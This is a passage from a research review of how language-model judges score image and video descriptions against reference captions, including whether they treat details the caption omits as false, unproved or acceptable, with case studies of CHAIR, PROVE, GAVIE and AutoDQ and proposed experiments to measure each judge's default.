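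AutoDQ's strictness does less harm than it might because many claims never reach the judge. Wang and colleagues tell ChatGPT to leave out static information, camera motions and needless descriptions of appearance when it extracts events, so a puppy's breed or collar would be dropped. The human descriptions were meant to be complete for the events that remain, "covering all events, actions, and motions". This is close to Motro's idea of declaring one part of a database complete. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) criticises the DREAM-1K descriptions for often omitting camera motion and rarely describing people's appearance or the setting in full. These gaps would make a strict judge unreliable if it checked every claim, but they matter little here because the judge checks only events.

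A model can still lose precision for describing events the annotator left out. Suppose the human description has six events, which is about the average, and a model correctly describes those six and four more. Its precision is 60%, although it invented nothing. *Tarsier2* (2025), which introduces a later version of Wang and colleagues' model, reports that the new version beat other open-source models on precision and recall, and concludes that its descriptions are more comprehensive and less hallucinatory. Inventing fewer events would raise precision, but so could learning which events annotators tend to write down, and the first Tarsier's training data included human annotators' descriptions of movie clips.

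*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares two ways of measuring a description's precision against three reference captions. The stricter and cruder method calculates the share of the description's content words that appear in at least one caption, so any content word missing from all three counts as an error. In the other method, Claude Haiku 4.5 splits the description into claims and gives each one of three labels, and precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and unsupported ones. Across 14 models, precision ranged from 0.31 to 0.64 with the first method and from 0.77 to 0.88 with the second. Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by the first method and first by the second. Much of the difference may come from paraphrase, since a word count penalises "sofa" when the caption has "couch". The second method also excludes claims with the third label, so they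 neither raise nor lower the score.

### Prompts that excuse unmentioned claims

*Frames2LoRA* (2026), a study of video models, exempts unmentioned details most clearly. Its judge scores a model's description from 0 to 5 for how much of a reference caption it covers. The prompt states that extra details are "not automatically wrong" and that the judge should record notable ones separately. Only missing facts and direct contradictions lower the score, and a contradiction requires that the description and the caption "cannot both be true". This definition excludes the closed-world reading, because a caption that leaves out a cat and a description that includes one can both be true.

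Because the score measures coverage, neither the puppy's real collar nor the invented cat changes it. A description could cover the whole caption, add a dozen invented details that don't contradict it, and still get 5. The separate record of extra details would help a developer find the invented ones, but somebody would have to check the record against the video.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, used a similar rule for questions that tested knowledge, such as what a chart shows. Their prompt tells GPT-4 to mark an answer incorrect "if it contradicts the reference answer". In their example, the reference answer says the volume of US imports fell significantly in 2009 and gives the size of the fall. The model's answer passes although it mentions only a decrease. Taken literally, the rule would also pass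 an answer that added an invented cause for the fall. The risk is smaller than with a caption, because the reference was written for the question and should at least answer it.

A strict-sounding instruction can have no effect on how a judge treats extra details. In *RefCaptioner* (2026), a judge receives a model's video caption along with questions and their reference answers, and decides whether the caption supports each answer. The instructions accept equivalent wording, but "unsupported inference is prohibited". The judge is testing the reference against the caption, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so under this rule it penalises the caption for omitting details. A related prompt has the judge check the caption for key points, and the paper's example rates "She pushes a chair across the snow" as only partial because it omits the chair's colour and the direction of movement. Neither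 prompt gives the judge a reason to mention details the caption adds.

All these exemptions cover invented details as well as real ones. A judge that also sees the image can be more selective. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, excuses an extra detail only if the image supports it.

### Prompts with no rule for extra details

Liu and colleagues wrote a second prompt for ordinary photographs, used in a method they call GAVIE. It has no rule about contradiction or omission. GPT-4 receives written descriptions of regions of an image, typically about 21, with coordinates for each. It acts as "a smart teacher" and gives each answer two scores from 0 to 10, one for following the instruction and one for accuracy. The accuracy criterion is "whether the response is accurate concerning the image content". GPT-4 cannot see the image, and the prompt includes no information about how complete the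 descriptions are.

Liu and colleagues published two examples of GPT-4's scoring. In the first, the descriptions cover a tray of rice, meat and vegetables, and the instruction tells the models to notice a red wine glass beside the white container. Two answers that affirmed the glass got 1 out of 10 for accuracy. GPT-4's justification for one score was that the descriptions didn't mention a glass, and for the other, that the answer made a claim "contradicting the image details". Nothing in the descriptions rules out a glass, so GPT-4 treated it as absent only because it was unmentioned, which is the closed-world reading. An answer that called the glass non-existent got 10, which fits the same reading, since a closed-world judge credits denials of whatever the descriptions omit.

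The second example is about the same tray and is harder to interpret. Two models answered "true" to the statement that the napkin is wrapped in the plastic spoon. GPT-4 gave them 1 each because the descriptions don't state this. A stronger reason would have been that the descriptions put both the spoon and the napkin in a plastic wrapper. A third model answered "false" and got 10, even though it also described the container as foam, which the descriptions never do, so GPT-4 did not penalize every detail missing from the descriptions.

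GPT-4's main verdict was probably right in both examples, and the test's design made that likely. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the misleading instructions about non-existent objects from the same kind of descriptions, also without the image, so an object missing from the descriptions was often one it had made up. The researchers removed instructions about facial expressions because the dataset's descriptions don't include them. But a model can still say, without being asked, that somebody is smiling, and the judge's prompt doesn't cover that.

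*AVHBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, reuses GAVIE with a small change. Under its prompt, the judge decides whether a response is accurate "concerning the audio-visual caption". This is better in one way, because the judge does have the caption. But the prompt doesn't specify whether a detail missing from the caption makes a response inaccurate, and *AVHBench* presents the score as a measure of hallucination.

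How a judge treats unmentioned details can affect research findings as well as scores. In *Hal-Eval*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had two models describe 5,000 COCO images, then gave GPT-4 the descriptions and the correct captions and had it find and classify the hallucinations. "Event hallucinations", in which a model invents an object and builds a story around it, made up a much larger share of the hallucinations in longer descriptions. The increase may well be real, since a model that writes more has more room to invent. But COCO captions are short, so a long description will also mention more real things that the captions omit. If GPT-4 counted any of these as invented, part of the increase came from the captions. Checking a sample of the supposed events against the images would show how large that part is.

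### A caption judge and a judge that saw the frames

Zhang and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Hound, using another judge whose prompt had no rule for extra details. This is the most informative such case here because they also compared the judge's scores with those of a judge that saw the video.

The judge, ChatGPT, received a detailed caption, a question, a reference answer and the model's answer. It rated the model's answer from 1 to 5 based on relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. For accuracy, ChatGPT had to check that the answer reflected the reference answer "without introducing factual inaccuracies". For completeness, it had to check that the answer covered everything necessary in the reference. If the model correctly added that a dancer wore green shoes, but neither the caption nor the reference answer mentioned shoes, ChatGPT had to decide for itself whether that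 was an inaccuracy, a harmless extra or a merit.

The second judge was GPT-4V, which scored the same answers from frames of the video. Zhang and colleagues took 200 videos from each of three datasets and used one question and two answers per video. After filtering by the software interface, 490 of the 600 videos had GPT-4V scores for both answers. ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5. The correlation between their scores was 0.47, so either judge's scores account for only about 22% of the variation in the other's. Excluding ties, both judges gave the same answer the higher score more than 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the results "cautiously support" judging by caption.

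Strict scoring would produce a gap in this direction whether the judge treated the extra details as false or as unproved. The two judges also differed in too many other ways to attribute the 0.6-point gap to the caption's omissions.

The most important difference is that only ChatGPT was given the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues describe both judges as following the same guidelines, and GPT-4V's prompt includes an instruction to compare the model's answer with the ground truth, but GPT-4V received only the frames, the question and the model's answer. If an answer left out half of what the reference contained, ChatGPT could see this and deduct points for completeness, while GPT-4V had to work out what a complete answer would contain. That alone could make GPT-4V more generous, even if both judges treated extra details identically.

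The two judges were also different models, and some models score more harshly than others. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues scored seven video models on existing benchmarks with several versions of ChatGPT. Replacing the March 2023 version with the June one lowered every model's average accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking. The gap of 0.6 between ChatGPT and GPT-4V could therefore be an ordinary difference in how harshly the two models score.

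The choice of answers may also have contributed. Each pair consisted of one answer that ChatGPT had preferred and one that it had not. Some of ChatGPT's low scores will have been too low, and some of its high scores too high. A second judge would tend to correct both, but there is no reason to expect the corrections to cancel exactly.

The agreement between the judges is no easier to interpret than the gap. GPT-4V wrote the captions from ten frames of each video, so if it misread something in the frames, ChatGPT could pick up the mistake from the caption and GPT-4V could repeat it when judging. ChatGPT also wrote the questions and reference answers from those captions, so the caption usually covers what the question asks, and unmentioned claims come mainly from answers that add details the question didn't ask for. No human scored the answers, so the comparison can't establish which judge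 was closer to the truth, and GPT-4V may have accepted invented details that ChatGPT was right to reject.

A cleaner comparison would have a single vision-language model score every answer twice, once from the caption and once from the frames, with the reference answer provided both times. The researchers would then count the claims in each answer that the caption doesn't mention. If the caption's omissions cause the gap between caption-based and frame-based scores, the gap should widen with the number of correct unmentioned claims and nearly vanish for answers that have none.

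### How to test a judge's default

The scattered evidence leans towards judges treating unmentioned details as false, or at least scoring them strictly. GPT-4 reported a contradiction where the descriptions only left out a wine glass. *Describe Anything* (2025) reports that VideoRefer-Bench, which scores descriptions against reference captions, counted its model's correct remarks about gestures and expressions as hallucinations. But researchers choose which examples to publish, so these may not be typical. The judges may also have been following their prompts rather than a default, as GPT-4 may have done on MMHal-Bench. The small judge in *Catching Hallucinated Citations* reversed its verdicts when its instructions changed, but it did so even for claims that the caption supported. None of these studies isolates how a judge treats omitted details.

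An experiment could distinguish the three policies using minimal pairs, which are answers that differ in only one detail. For example, the caption "A photo of four puppies placed on a light blue rug" supports the answer "There are four puppies". The experiment would add sentences to this answer one at a time and record whether the judge credits each one. Each policy should produce a different pattern of credited sentences.

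| Added sentence | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading, strict scoring | Open-world reading, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They are on a rug." | credit | credit | credit |
| "One wears a red collar." | no credit | no credit | credit |
| "There is no cat." | credit | no credit | credit |
| "The rug is red." | no credit | no credit | no credit |

The collar separates lenient scoring from the other two policies, but only the denial of a cat separates a judge that treats unmentioned details as false from one that treats them as unproved. Judges might mark down any denial because denials are odd in a description, so the experiment also needs one that the caption supports, such as "There is no fifth puppy."

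The important comparison is between the sentence about the collar and the one about the rug, because both make the answer longer. Comparing the collar sentence with the original short answer would mix how the judge treats omissions with how answer length affects its scores. Testing the same sentence with a blue collar would also help. The caption gives no reason to prefer either colour, so a judge that consistently scores the true one higher is using other information, perhaps from the question or from a description of the photograph in its training data.

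Researchers could run every version under three prompts: one with no rule, one that tells the judge to treat omitted details as false, and one that tells it to penalise only contradictions. If the scores under the first prompt match those under the second, the judge treats omitted details as false by default. If they match neither the second nor the third, the judge's scores may depend on how likely the caption was to mention the detail. Adding "A cat sits behind them" would test this, because the judge should then penalise the cat more than the collar.

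The experiment needs many photographs because judges' scores are noisy. When Liu and colleagues ran GAVIE five times, they reported standard deviations of up to 2.46 on its ten-point scale. They also say that an answer's scores always stayed within one grade, such as 6 to 8, which is hard to reconcile with a deviation that large if it measures variation between runs. If it does, the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, too large to detect a one-point penalty from any one pair. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.35, which is small enough to detect the penalty.

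An easier test would replace the scores with labels. The judge would read a caption and a sentence that the caption leaves open, then label the sentence supported, contradicted or neither. The share labeled contradicted would show how often the judge mistakes an unknown detail for a false one. AutoDQ already collects such labels from ChatGPT, so somebody with the DREAM-1K results could check by hand how many of the events marked contradicted are merely missing from the human description. Relabeling those events as neither wouldn't change AutoDQ's precision, which gives no credit for either label, but it would lower a count of hallucinations based on contradicted events. Even a judge that passes this test might behave differently when it has to give a whole answer one score from 1 to 5, with no way to record that a detail is unknown.

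## Correct details that judges mark as false

Strict scoring penalizes some answers more than others. Captions seldom mention some kinds of detail, so a model that reports them keeps losing points even when it describes the image accurately.

### The details that captions leave out

The table has an example of each of six such kinds. The claims about the puppies, the keyboard and the traffic light come from published cases, and the other two are invented. We assume all six are true.

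| Kind of detail | What the caption mentions | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breed or species | four puppies on a rug | "They are labradoodles." |
| Material or texture | a lamp on a table | "The table is made of rough, unvarnished wood." |
| Part of an object | a laptop | "Its keyboard is visible." |
| Small or background object | cars on a street | "There is a traffic light in the distance." |
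| Text in the image | a bus at a stop | "The bus is on route 42." |
| Exact position | four puppies on a rug | "One is standing, with its right paw at the bottom of the picture." |

Captioners omit these details for different reasons. Many people can't name a breed. The table's wood rarely matters to anyone describing the room, a laptop's keyboard is too obvious to mention, and a distant traffic light is easy to overlook. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely include positions, even when the instructions ask for them.

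A language model judge can accept details that a caption implies but doesn't state. If the caption mentions a laptop, the judge should accept that it has a keyboard, but the caption doesn't imply a sticker on the lid. Marking an unstated detail as false is hardest to justify when the detail is a breed, a type of wood or a route number, because each must have some value and leaving it out of the caption isn't evidence against the claim.

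Even a very detailed caption can omit or misstate many of an image's details. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compiled about 50 multiple-choice questions for each of 400 images, on matters such as the texture of a table or what stands on its left side. A language model then answered them from a caption alone. It got 52.6% right with captions by GPT-4V, which had been instructed to be very detailed, and 13.4% with captions by Idefics2-8B, a much terser model. Guessing among four options would have got about 25% right, so the language model evidently didn't guess when a caption lacked the answer. A judge with GPT-4V's captions as its reference would have had no information, or wrong information, on nearly half of these details.

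### What a 136-word caption still omits

Prabhu and colleagues built PROVE to avoid penalising answers like the one about the labradoodles, mainly by using much fuller descriptions. They used 5,000 images from the test set of DOCCI, a dataset whose human-written captions average 136 words. A language model had already broken each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations with about 41 entries per image. The entries for the puppies include "puppy", "puppy, count: 4" and "puppy, breed: labradoodle".

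GPT-4o wrote 10 to 15 question-answer pairs for each image, and a short program for each pair that looks up the answer in the scene graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded pairs whose program failed or returned a different answer. They then removed about half of the rest for being trivial, ambiguous, duplicated or unsupported by the image, which left about 10,600 pairs. People who checked 170 pairs judged 95.9% of the questions relevant and 98.2% of the answers correct.

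To score a model's answer, PROVE breaks it into entries of the same form. Helpfulness is the share of the reference answer's entries that the model's answer recovers, leaving out whatever the question already gives away. Truthfulness is a form of precision, the share of the answer's own entries that either the caption or the image supports:

truthfulness = (1/n) × Σ 1[max(s(t), v(t)) > 0.75].

Here n is the number of entries in the answer, and the sum runs over each entry t. s(t) is the similarity between t and the closest entry in the caption's scene graph, and v(t) is a visual model's estimate of the probability that the image shows t. The bracket equals 1 if either s(t) or v(t) exceeds 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so including v(t) can raise the score but never lower it.

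Without v(t), the formula is a strict scorer that uses only the caption. "There are four labradoodle puppies" has three entries, all in the scene graph of the long description, so it scores 100%. A scene graph of the short caption would contain the puppies and their number but not their breed, so the same answer would score 67%.

In a second human study, people rated answers from four models for helpfulness and truthfulness. Prabhu and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from PROVE and from three language models acting as judges. The table gives the correlations.

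| Scorer | Correlation for truthfulness | Correlation for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B), a model specialised in evaluation | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| PROVE | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| PROVE without the image check | 0.39 | same |

All three judges did worse on truthfulness than on helpfulness. Missing details could explain this, since a judge mostly needs a good reference answer to assess helpfulness but needs information about anything the model might mention to assess truthfulness. However, the paper's main text doesn't specify what evidence the judges received, so their low correlations only weakly support this explanation.

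The last row is better evidence because only the image check changed. Without it, PROVE understated truthfulness by 15% on average, and its correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.39. So even with a caption more than ten times as long as the short one about the puppies, a strict scorer's ratings were still well below the human ones. The lower correlation matters more than the lower average. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't have changed the correlation, so the caption's gaps must have lowered some scores more than others, and adding 15% to every score wouldn't correct that.

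The 15% is only a rough measure of the effect of omissions. Some of it probably comes from differences in wording. For instance, one DOCCI caption describes a small wooden structure "resembling a hut" where two models wrote "birdhouse", and the similarity measure may not match such pairs. On the other hand, GPT-4o wrote every PROVE question from the caption, so the caption always covers the subject of the question, and only details that an answer adds can be missing from it. A model asked simply to describe the photograph would probably include more details that the caption lacks.

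With the image check, PROVE overstated truthfulness by 11%, mainly because the visual model accepted false claims. If this figure and the earlier 15% shortfall are on the same scale, the check raised the average score by 26 points. The correlation still improved, so the check was accepting true claims that had been marked false more reliably than it was accepting false ones. A different visual model, OFA, raised the correlation only to 0.45.

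### What audits of CHAIR found

CHAIR, an older and cruder scorer from 2018, had the same trouble with missing details. It uses a fixed rule rather than a language model. It searches a description for words naming any of COCO's 80 kinds of object, and counts a hallucination if it finds one that is in neither COCO's object annotations for the image nor the human captions. This is a closed-world assumption, since objects missing from those sources are treated as absent from the image, but it covers only the 80 kinds and draws on more evidence than a single caption provides.

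Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 randomly chosen COCO images and inspected what CHAIR flagged as hallucinations. Over 55% of the flags were unjustified. Some were for correct details missing from the references, such as a laptop's keyboard, a traffic light, or the table that other objects stood on. Others came from matching words without regard to context. CHAIR counted "toilet bowl" as a bowl, "orange juice" as an orange, and a mention of seats for passengers as a passenger. It also flagged a car that the description said was absent.

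The 55% combines both causes, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much each contributed, so it doesn't show what share of the flags came from incomplete references. It also isn't an error rate for language-model judges, because any competent one wouldn't classify a toilet bowl as tableware.

In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected 25,497 mentions of objects from image descriptions by five models. GPT-4o judged from the text alone whether each mention asserted that the object was there. "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't assert that there are people, and "a painting of a ship" doesn't assert that there is a ship. Denials also counted as non-assertive, as did hedges such as "possibly a remote control". Non-assertive mentions made up about 2% of the hallucinations CHAIR counted for LLaVA-1.5, but 28% to 37% of those for the four newer models.

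The 2024 audit also used LLaVA-1.5, so non-assertive mentions can explain very little of its 55%. This makes incomplete references a likelier main cause but doesn't prove it. Hsu and colleagues excluded compounds like "orange juice", and their word list omits broad terms that CHAIR matches, such as "table" and "passenger". Errors over these words may account for much of the rest.

Their results also contain a more direct sign of incomplete references. They labelled an asserted object as hallucinated if it was missing from COCO's annotations, but under CHAIR an object also counts as present if a human caption names it. By that rule, 8% of LLaVA-1.5's supposed hallucinations and between 26% and 36% of the newer models' did not count as hallucinations. Most of these objects were probably in the photograph and missed by the annotators, since someone who had seen it mentioned them. A few may not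 have been, because people also write things like "waiting for the bus" when no bus is in view. Human captions also leave out many objects, so the real share of correct objects among the supposed hallucinations could well be higher.

Both kinds of false alarm made up a larger share of the flags for the newer models, mainly because these models make fewer real mistakes. According to COCO's annotations, 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 described as present were absent, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for the newer models.

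THRONE, a later metric, uses a language model to judge whether the description implies that each object exists, but this doesn't solve the wording problem either. It counted about half of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, roughly the same share as CHAIR. It handled denials much better than CHAIR but did worse on objects in pictures, such as the painted ship.

### How a detailed answer loses to a terse one

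Omissions would be a tolerable nuisance if they lowered every model's score equally. They don't, because some models report more of the details that captions omit. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, as before, and let r now be the average mention rate of its true claims. If the caption has no errors and the judge compares correctly, the expected strict score is

S = pr.

The ranking of two equally accurate models therefore depends on r, which depends on how closely each model's choice of details matches a captioner's. Suppose a terse model makes ten claims about the main objects in an image, and nine are true. A detailed model makes the same ten claims and adds ten about textures, small objects and positions, of which nine are also true. The caption confirms eight of the nine true claims about main objects but only two of the nine true additions.

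| Model | Claims | True | Confirmed by the caption | Accuracy | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 10 | 9 | 8 | 90% | 80% |
| Detailed | 20 | 18 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

The detailed model makes twice as many true statements but scores 30 points lower. Even if all 20 of its claims were true and the caption confirmed them at the same rates, it would still score only about 56%.

Lee and colleagues compared two metrics that break a caption into claims and check each one. FactScore checks the claims only against a reference caption, while their own metric has GPT-4o use the image as well. On captions by two fairly weak models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the metrics matched human preferences about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.70. When they added hallucination-free captions that people had written for the same images, the correlation for their own metric fell to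 0.61, but FactScore's fell to 0.18 because it scored the human captions too low.

They attribute the collapse to style, since the added captions were phrased differently from the references. It could also have happened because different writers notice different things, and FactScore doesn't count a correct detail that the reference's writer left out. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A language model that checks claims one at a time shouldn't be very sensitive to phrasing, so the choice of details seems at least as likely a cause.

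A judge that can see the image may still mark details as false when the reference caption omits them. In another test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o received an image, one person's caption to score and another person's caption as the reference. The factuality score was only 62.8 out of 100, although the scored caption was meant to be entirely true. They attribute the low score to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images. GPT-4o may also have rejected claims because they weren't in the reference caption.

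The penalty probably grows towards the end of a long description. Feng and colleagues found that models turn to smaller objects later in a description, and small objects are among the details captions tend to omit. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions by six models with claims drawn from detailed human captions. The share of sentences that neither matched nor contradicted any of the reference's claims, weighted by the kind of claim, rose from about 10% in the first quarter of a description to 28% in the last. Some of these unmatched sentences are empty, such as remarks about a calm and pleasant atmosphere, and others are correct details that the reference lacks. Hu and colleagues count unmatched sentences separately from contradicted ones, but under strict scoring neither would earn credit.

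It is hard to tell from published rankings how much of a terse model's lead is unfair. On PROVE, the small model LLaVA-1.5 (7B) beat GPT-4o on truthfulness, 87.3 to 85.7, but trailed well behind it on helpfulness. The gap in truthfulness was 1.0 point for specific questions and 2.6 for requests to describe something. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that open-ended questions lead to more hallucination. They may be right, but a longer answer also gives a model more chances to mention something true that the caption lacks and the visual model can't confirm.

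One of their examples shows how this could happen. Asked what was on a tree, LLaVA-1.5 answered only that there was a birdhouse, and scored 83.3 for truthfulness. GPT-4o added that the birdhouse was wooden and had a round object inside, apparently a clock or a barometer, with a chain hanging down, and scored 77.3. Another question about the same photograph mentions a pocket watch, so GPT-4o's addition was close to the truth.

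A model that writes terse captions can also deserve its higher score, because mentioning only the obvious gives it fewer opportunities to be wrong. On Lee and colleagues' metric, which uses the image, Idefics2-8B scored 85.2 for factuality and GPT-4V 78.6, although Idefics2's captions answered only about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4V's. Finding out whether a detailed model really is less accurate requires checking its rejected claims against the images.

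Incomplete references don't always change how methods rank. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of methods for reducing hallucination, tested this by deleting 10% or 20% of the object annotations for 200 COCO images, in one version removing small objects preferentially, and the ranking stayed the same. But CONCOR uses the annotations to construct questions about supposedly absent objects, so a missing annotation can make a question invalid, but it does so for every method. In free descriptions, missing annotations most affect the model that adds the most details beyond the reference.

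### When strict scoring is justified

The usual defence of strict scoring is that a judge should reward only what the evidence warrants. A model that guesses a breed correctly hasn't shown that it can recognise it. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* applies this standard to human annotators. Its 2026 guide counts a statement as a hallucination if it is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be, given the provided image". Annotators should mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. By this standard, even "labradoodle" might be doubtful if the photograph didn't distinguish the puppies from other curly-coated dogs.

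Those annotators can see the image, however, so they have the same evidence as the model. If they can't verify that the beach is in Thailand, the model presumably couldn't either. A text-only judge has less evidence than the model whose answer it scores. The red collar is clearly visible in the photograph, so a model that mentions it isn't guessing, even though the captioner left it out. A judge working from the caption would refuse credit for both the collar and Thailand, although the model had good grounds only for the collar.

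The defence therefore holds when the judge has evidence at least as good as the model's for the kind of claim being judged. This is true when the model had to answer from the same caption, as text-only GPT-4 did in LLaVA's original evaluation. It is nearly true when the reference is close to complete, as the DREAM-1K descriptions were meant to be for events.

Strict scoring can also be the better policy when accepting an invention does more harm than rejecting a true detail. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and let q again be the chance that an unmentioned claim is true. Strict scoring then does less harm when

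q < k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, this is the earlier threshold of one half. In the earlier hypothetical example, 78% of the collars that captions didn't confirm were real, so strict scoring would be the better rule for collars only if an invented collar did more than 3.6 times as much harm as a rejected real one, which nobody is likely to believe. A developer might set k far higher for traffic lights in an assistant that describes streets to blind people. That would justify withholding credit for a traffic light the caption doesn't mention, but not recording it as a hallucination.

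## Invented details that judges accept

Lenient scoring would have credited the labradoodles, the laptop's keyboard and the distant traffic light. But it also credits false claims that the caption doesn't contradict, so it accepts invented details about things the captioner had no reason to mention. It still rejects a fifth puppy when the caption gives four, a red rug when the caption gives light blue, or a crowd on a street that the caption calls empty.

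### Which inventions get through

The table gives one example of each of five kinds of invented detail. The park example comes from a case that Zou and colleagues published, but the park's name is made up. The other examples are hypothetical. All the added details are assumed to be false.

| Kind of invention | What the caption mentions | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual object | a kitchen with a wooden table | "A refrigerator stands against the wall." |
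| Default colour or material | a fire engine outside a station | "The fire engine is red." |
| Likely action | a dog on a lawn with a ball | "The dog is waiting for someone to throw the ball." |
| Mood | two people at a restaurant table | "They are enjoying a relaxed evening." |
| Plausible name | a bench in a park | "The inscription on the bench reads Riverside Park." |

Judges are more likely to accept some invented details than others. People will probably mention an unusual colour, such as a yellow fire engine or green bananas. If the invented detail is that the fire engine is red, the caption will then contradict it, and lenient scoring will catch the mistake. But people hardly ever mention that a kitchen has no refrigerator. They may not bother to list a refrigerator that is there, either, so a caption that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that the kitchen lacks one.

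Some invented details are whole events. Jiang and colleagues give two examples of these event hallucinations, a kangaroo hopping near some zebras and a dog chasing a squirrel that "has invaded its playtime". A caption that mentions only zebras doesn't contradict the kangaroo, so a judge that strictly applied lenient scoring would accept it. A judge with some common sense might not, because zebras and kangaroos live on different continents, but it would still accept the dog chasing a squirrel.

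### The argument from plausibility

Common sense might therefore seem to make lenient scoring safer. The judge would credit unmentioned claims unless they were far-fetched. The main argument against relying on this has two premises:

1. A judge without the image can rate an unmentioned claim only by how plausible it is, given the caption and general knowledge.
2. Vision-language models tend to invent what usually goes with a scene, and such inventions are plausible.

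If both are true, a judge relying on common sense will reject invented kangaroos, which are rare, but accept invented refrigerators, which are common. Lenient judging would then be least reliable for the details that models invent most often.

The first premise has a mathematical version. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, consider a judge that scores two versions of the same reasoning about an image. The versions differ in one visual detail, which is true in one and false in the other, and the text gives no hint as to which is which. A judge without the image can't favour the true version more often than the false one. If it gives both the same score in a share t of the pairs, it scores the true version higher in a share

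b = (1 − t) / 2,

which is never more than one half.

A caption helps with the details it covers, but the same limit applies to a detail it omits if the false version is as plausible as the true one given the caption. Strict and lenient scoring both do worse than the limit because they give the two versions the same score. Every pair is therefore a tie, so t is 1 and b is 0.

Khanbayov and Kurban also ran five open-weight judges without the images on four sets of questions, mostly about charts and misleading figures. None of the 20 results differed reliably from 0.5, and the highest was 0.64. The sets had only 16 to 104 questions each, so the tests could have missed a modest advantage, but the results fit the theory.

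An answer contains clues other than plausibility, though, so the premise as stated is too strong. One clue is a detail's position in the answer. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six open models describe 5,000 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to label the objects as real or hallucinated. For a random pair of one real and one hallucinated object, the hallucinated one came later in its description 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A text-only judge could use this to doubt the last few details of a long answer.

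A detail's position in a caption would be a poor clue to whether it was invented. When Chen and colleagues told the models to begin with the smallest and least obvious things, hallucinations came much earlier, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B, detection methods that depended on position fell to near chance. CHAIR's false alarms may also exaggerate the tendency for hallucinations to come late, since models tend to mention small objects late. A judge that marked down late details would then penalise the models that describe images most thoroughly.

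### Do models invent what usually goes with a scene?

The classic evidence for the second premise comes from POPE, a benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. It asks a model yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For questions whose answer is no, they chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, and from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, which they called adversarial. If the photograph shows a dining table, for example, an adversarial question might ask about a chair that isn't there. The models of the time generally did worst on adversarial questions.

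POPE tests whether a model accepts an object that someone else suggests, whereas Chen and colleagues studied objects that models brought up themselves. They kept each description but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, then checked whether the model still predicted the hallucinated object at the same point in the text. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based, since the model didn't need the photograph to produce it. They found language-based hallucinations in all six models they tested, including some fairly recent ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

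If a model still hallucinates an object when the photograph is removed, the preceding words made that object likely. A text-only judge reads the same words and has learned from similar text, so it will probably rate the object as likely too. The judge doesn't have the photograph, the only thing that could correct this shared bias.

The experiment doesn't establish that most hallucinations arise this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that late hallucinations may occur because models infer new objects from those they have already named, which fits the premise. They also suggest that models leave small, inconspicuous objects until last, and that these are harder to recognise. This explanation fits less well, because a model that mistakes a distant mailbox for a fire hydrant has misread the image, and the error may be plausible only because both objects stand on streets.

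Expectations also override the input in stronger models. Khanbayov and Kurban cite *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), in which Vo and colleagues found that frontier models could miss a change to an image even with the two versions side by side. Researchers disagree about whether the models fail to perceive such changes or perceive them and then discount them. The distinction matters little for a text-only judge, because either failure produces the expected answer rather than the true one.

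The evidence therefore supports the second premise well as a general tendency for objects. It is much weaker for colours, moods and place names, where there are telling examples but no comparable counts.

### How judges do with and without the image

There is less evidence about judges accepting invented details than about judges rejecting true ones. No published study seems to measure how often a text-only judge with a caption accepts plausible false details planted in otherwise correct answers. In the closest tests, the judge either has no caption or can see the image.

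Khanbayov and Kurban planted a single false visual detail in a correct piece of reasoning, kept the wording fluent, and measured how often a judge that had the image scored the original higher. Averaged over the four sets of questions, Gemini-3.5-Flash did so 87% of the time and VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to check reasoning, 85%. GPT-4o scored 65%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 50% and Llama-3.2-Vision 48%. Ties count as failures, so a score of 50% can still be better than guessing. The image clearly helped the best judges, which did far better than a judge could without it. Several older judges scored so close to 50% that a good caption might have served them as well as the image.

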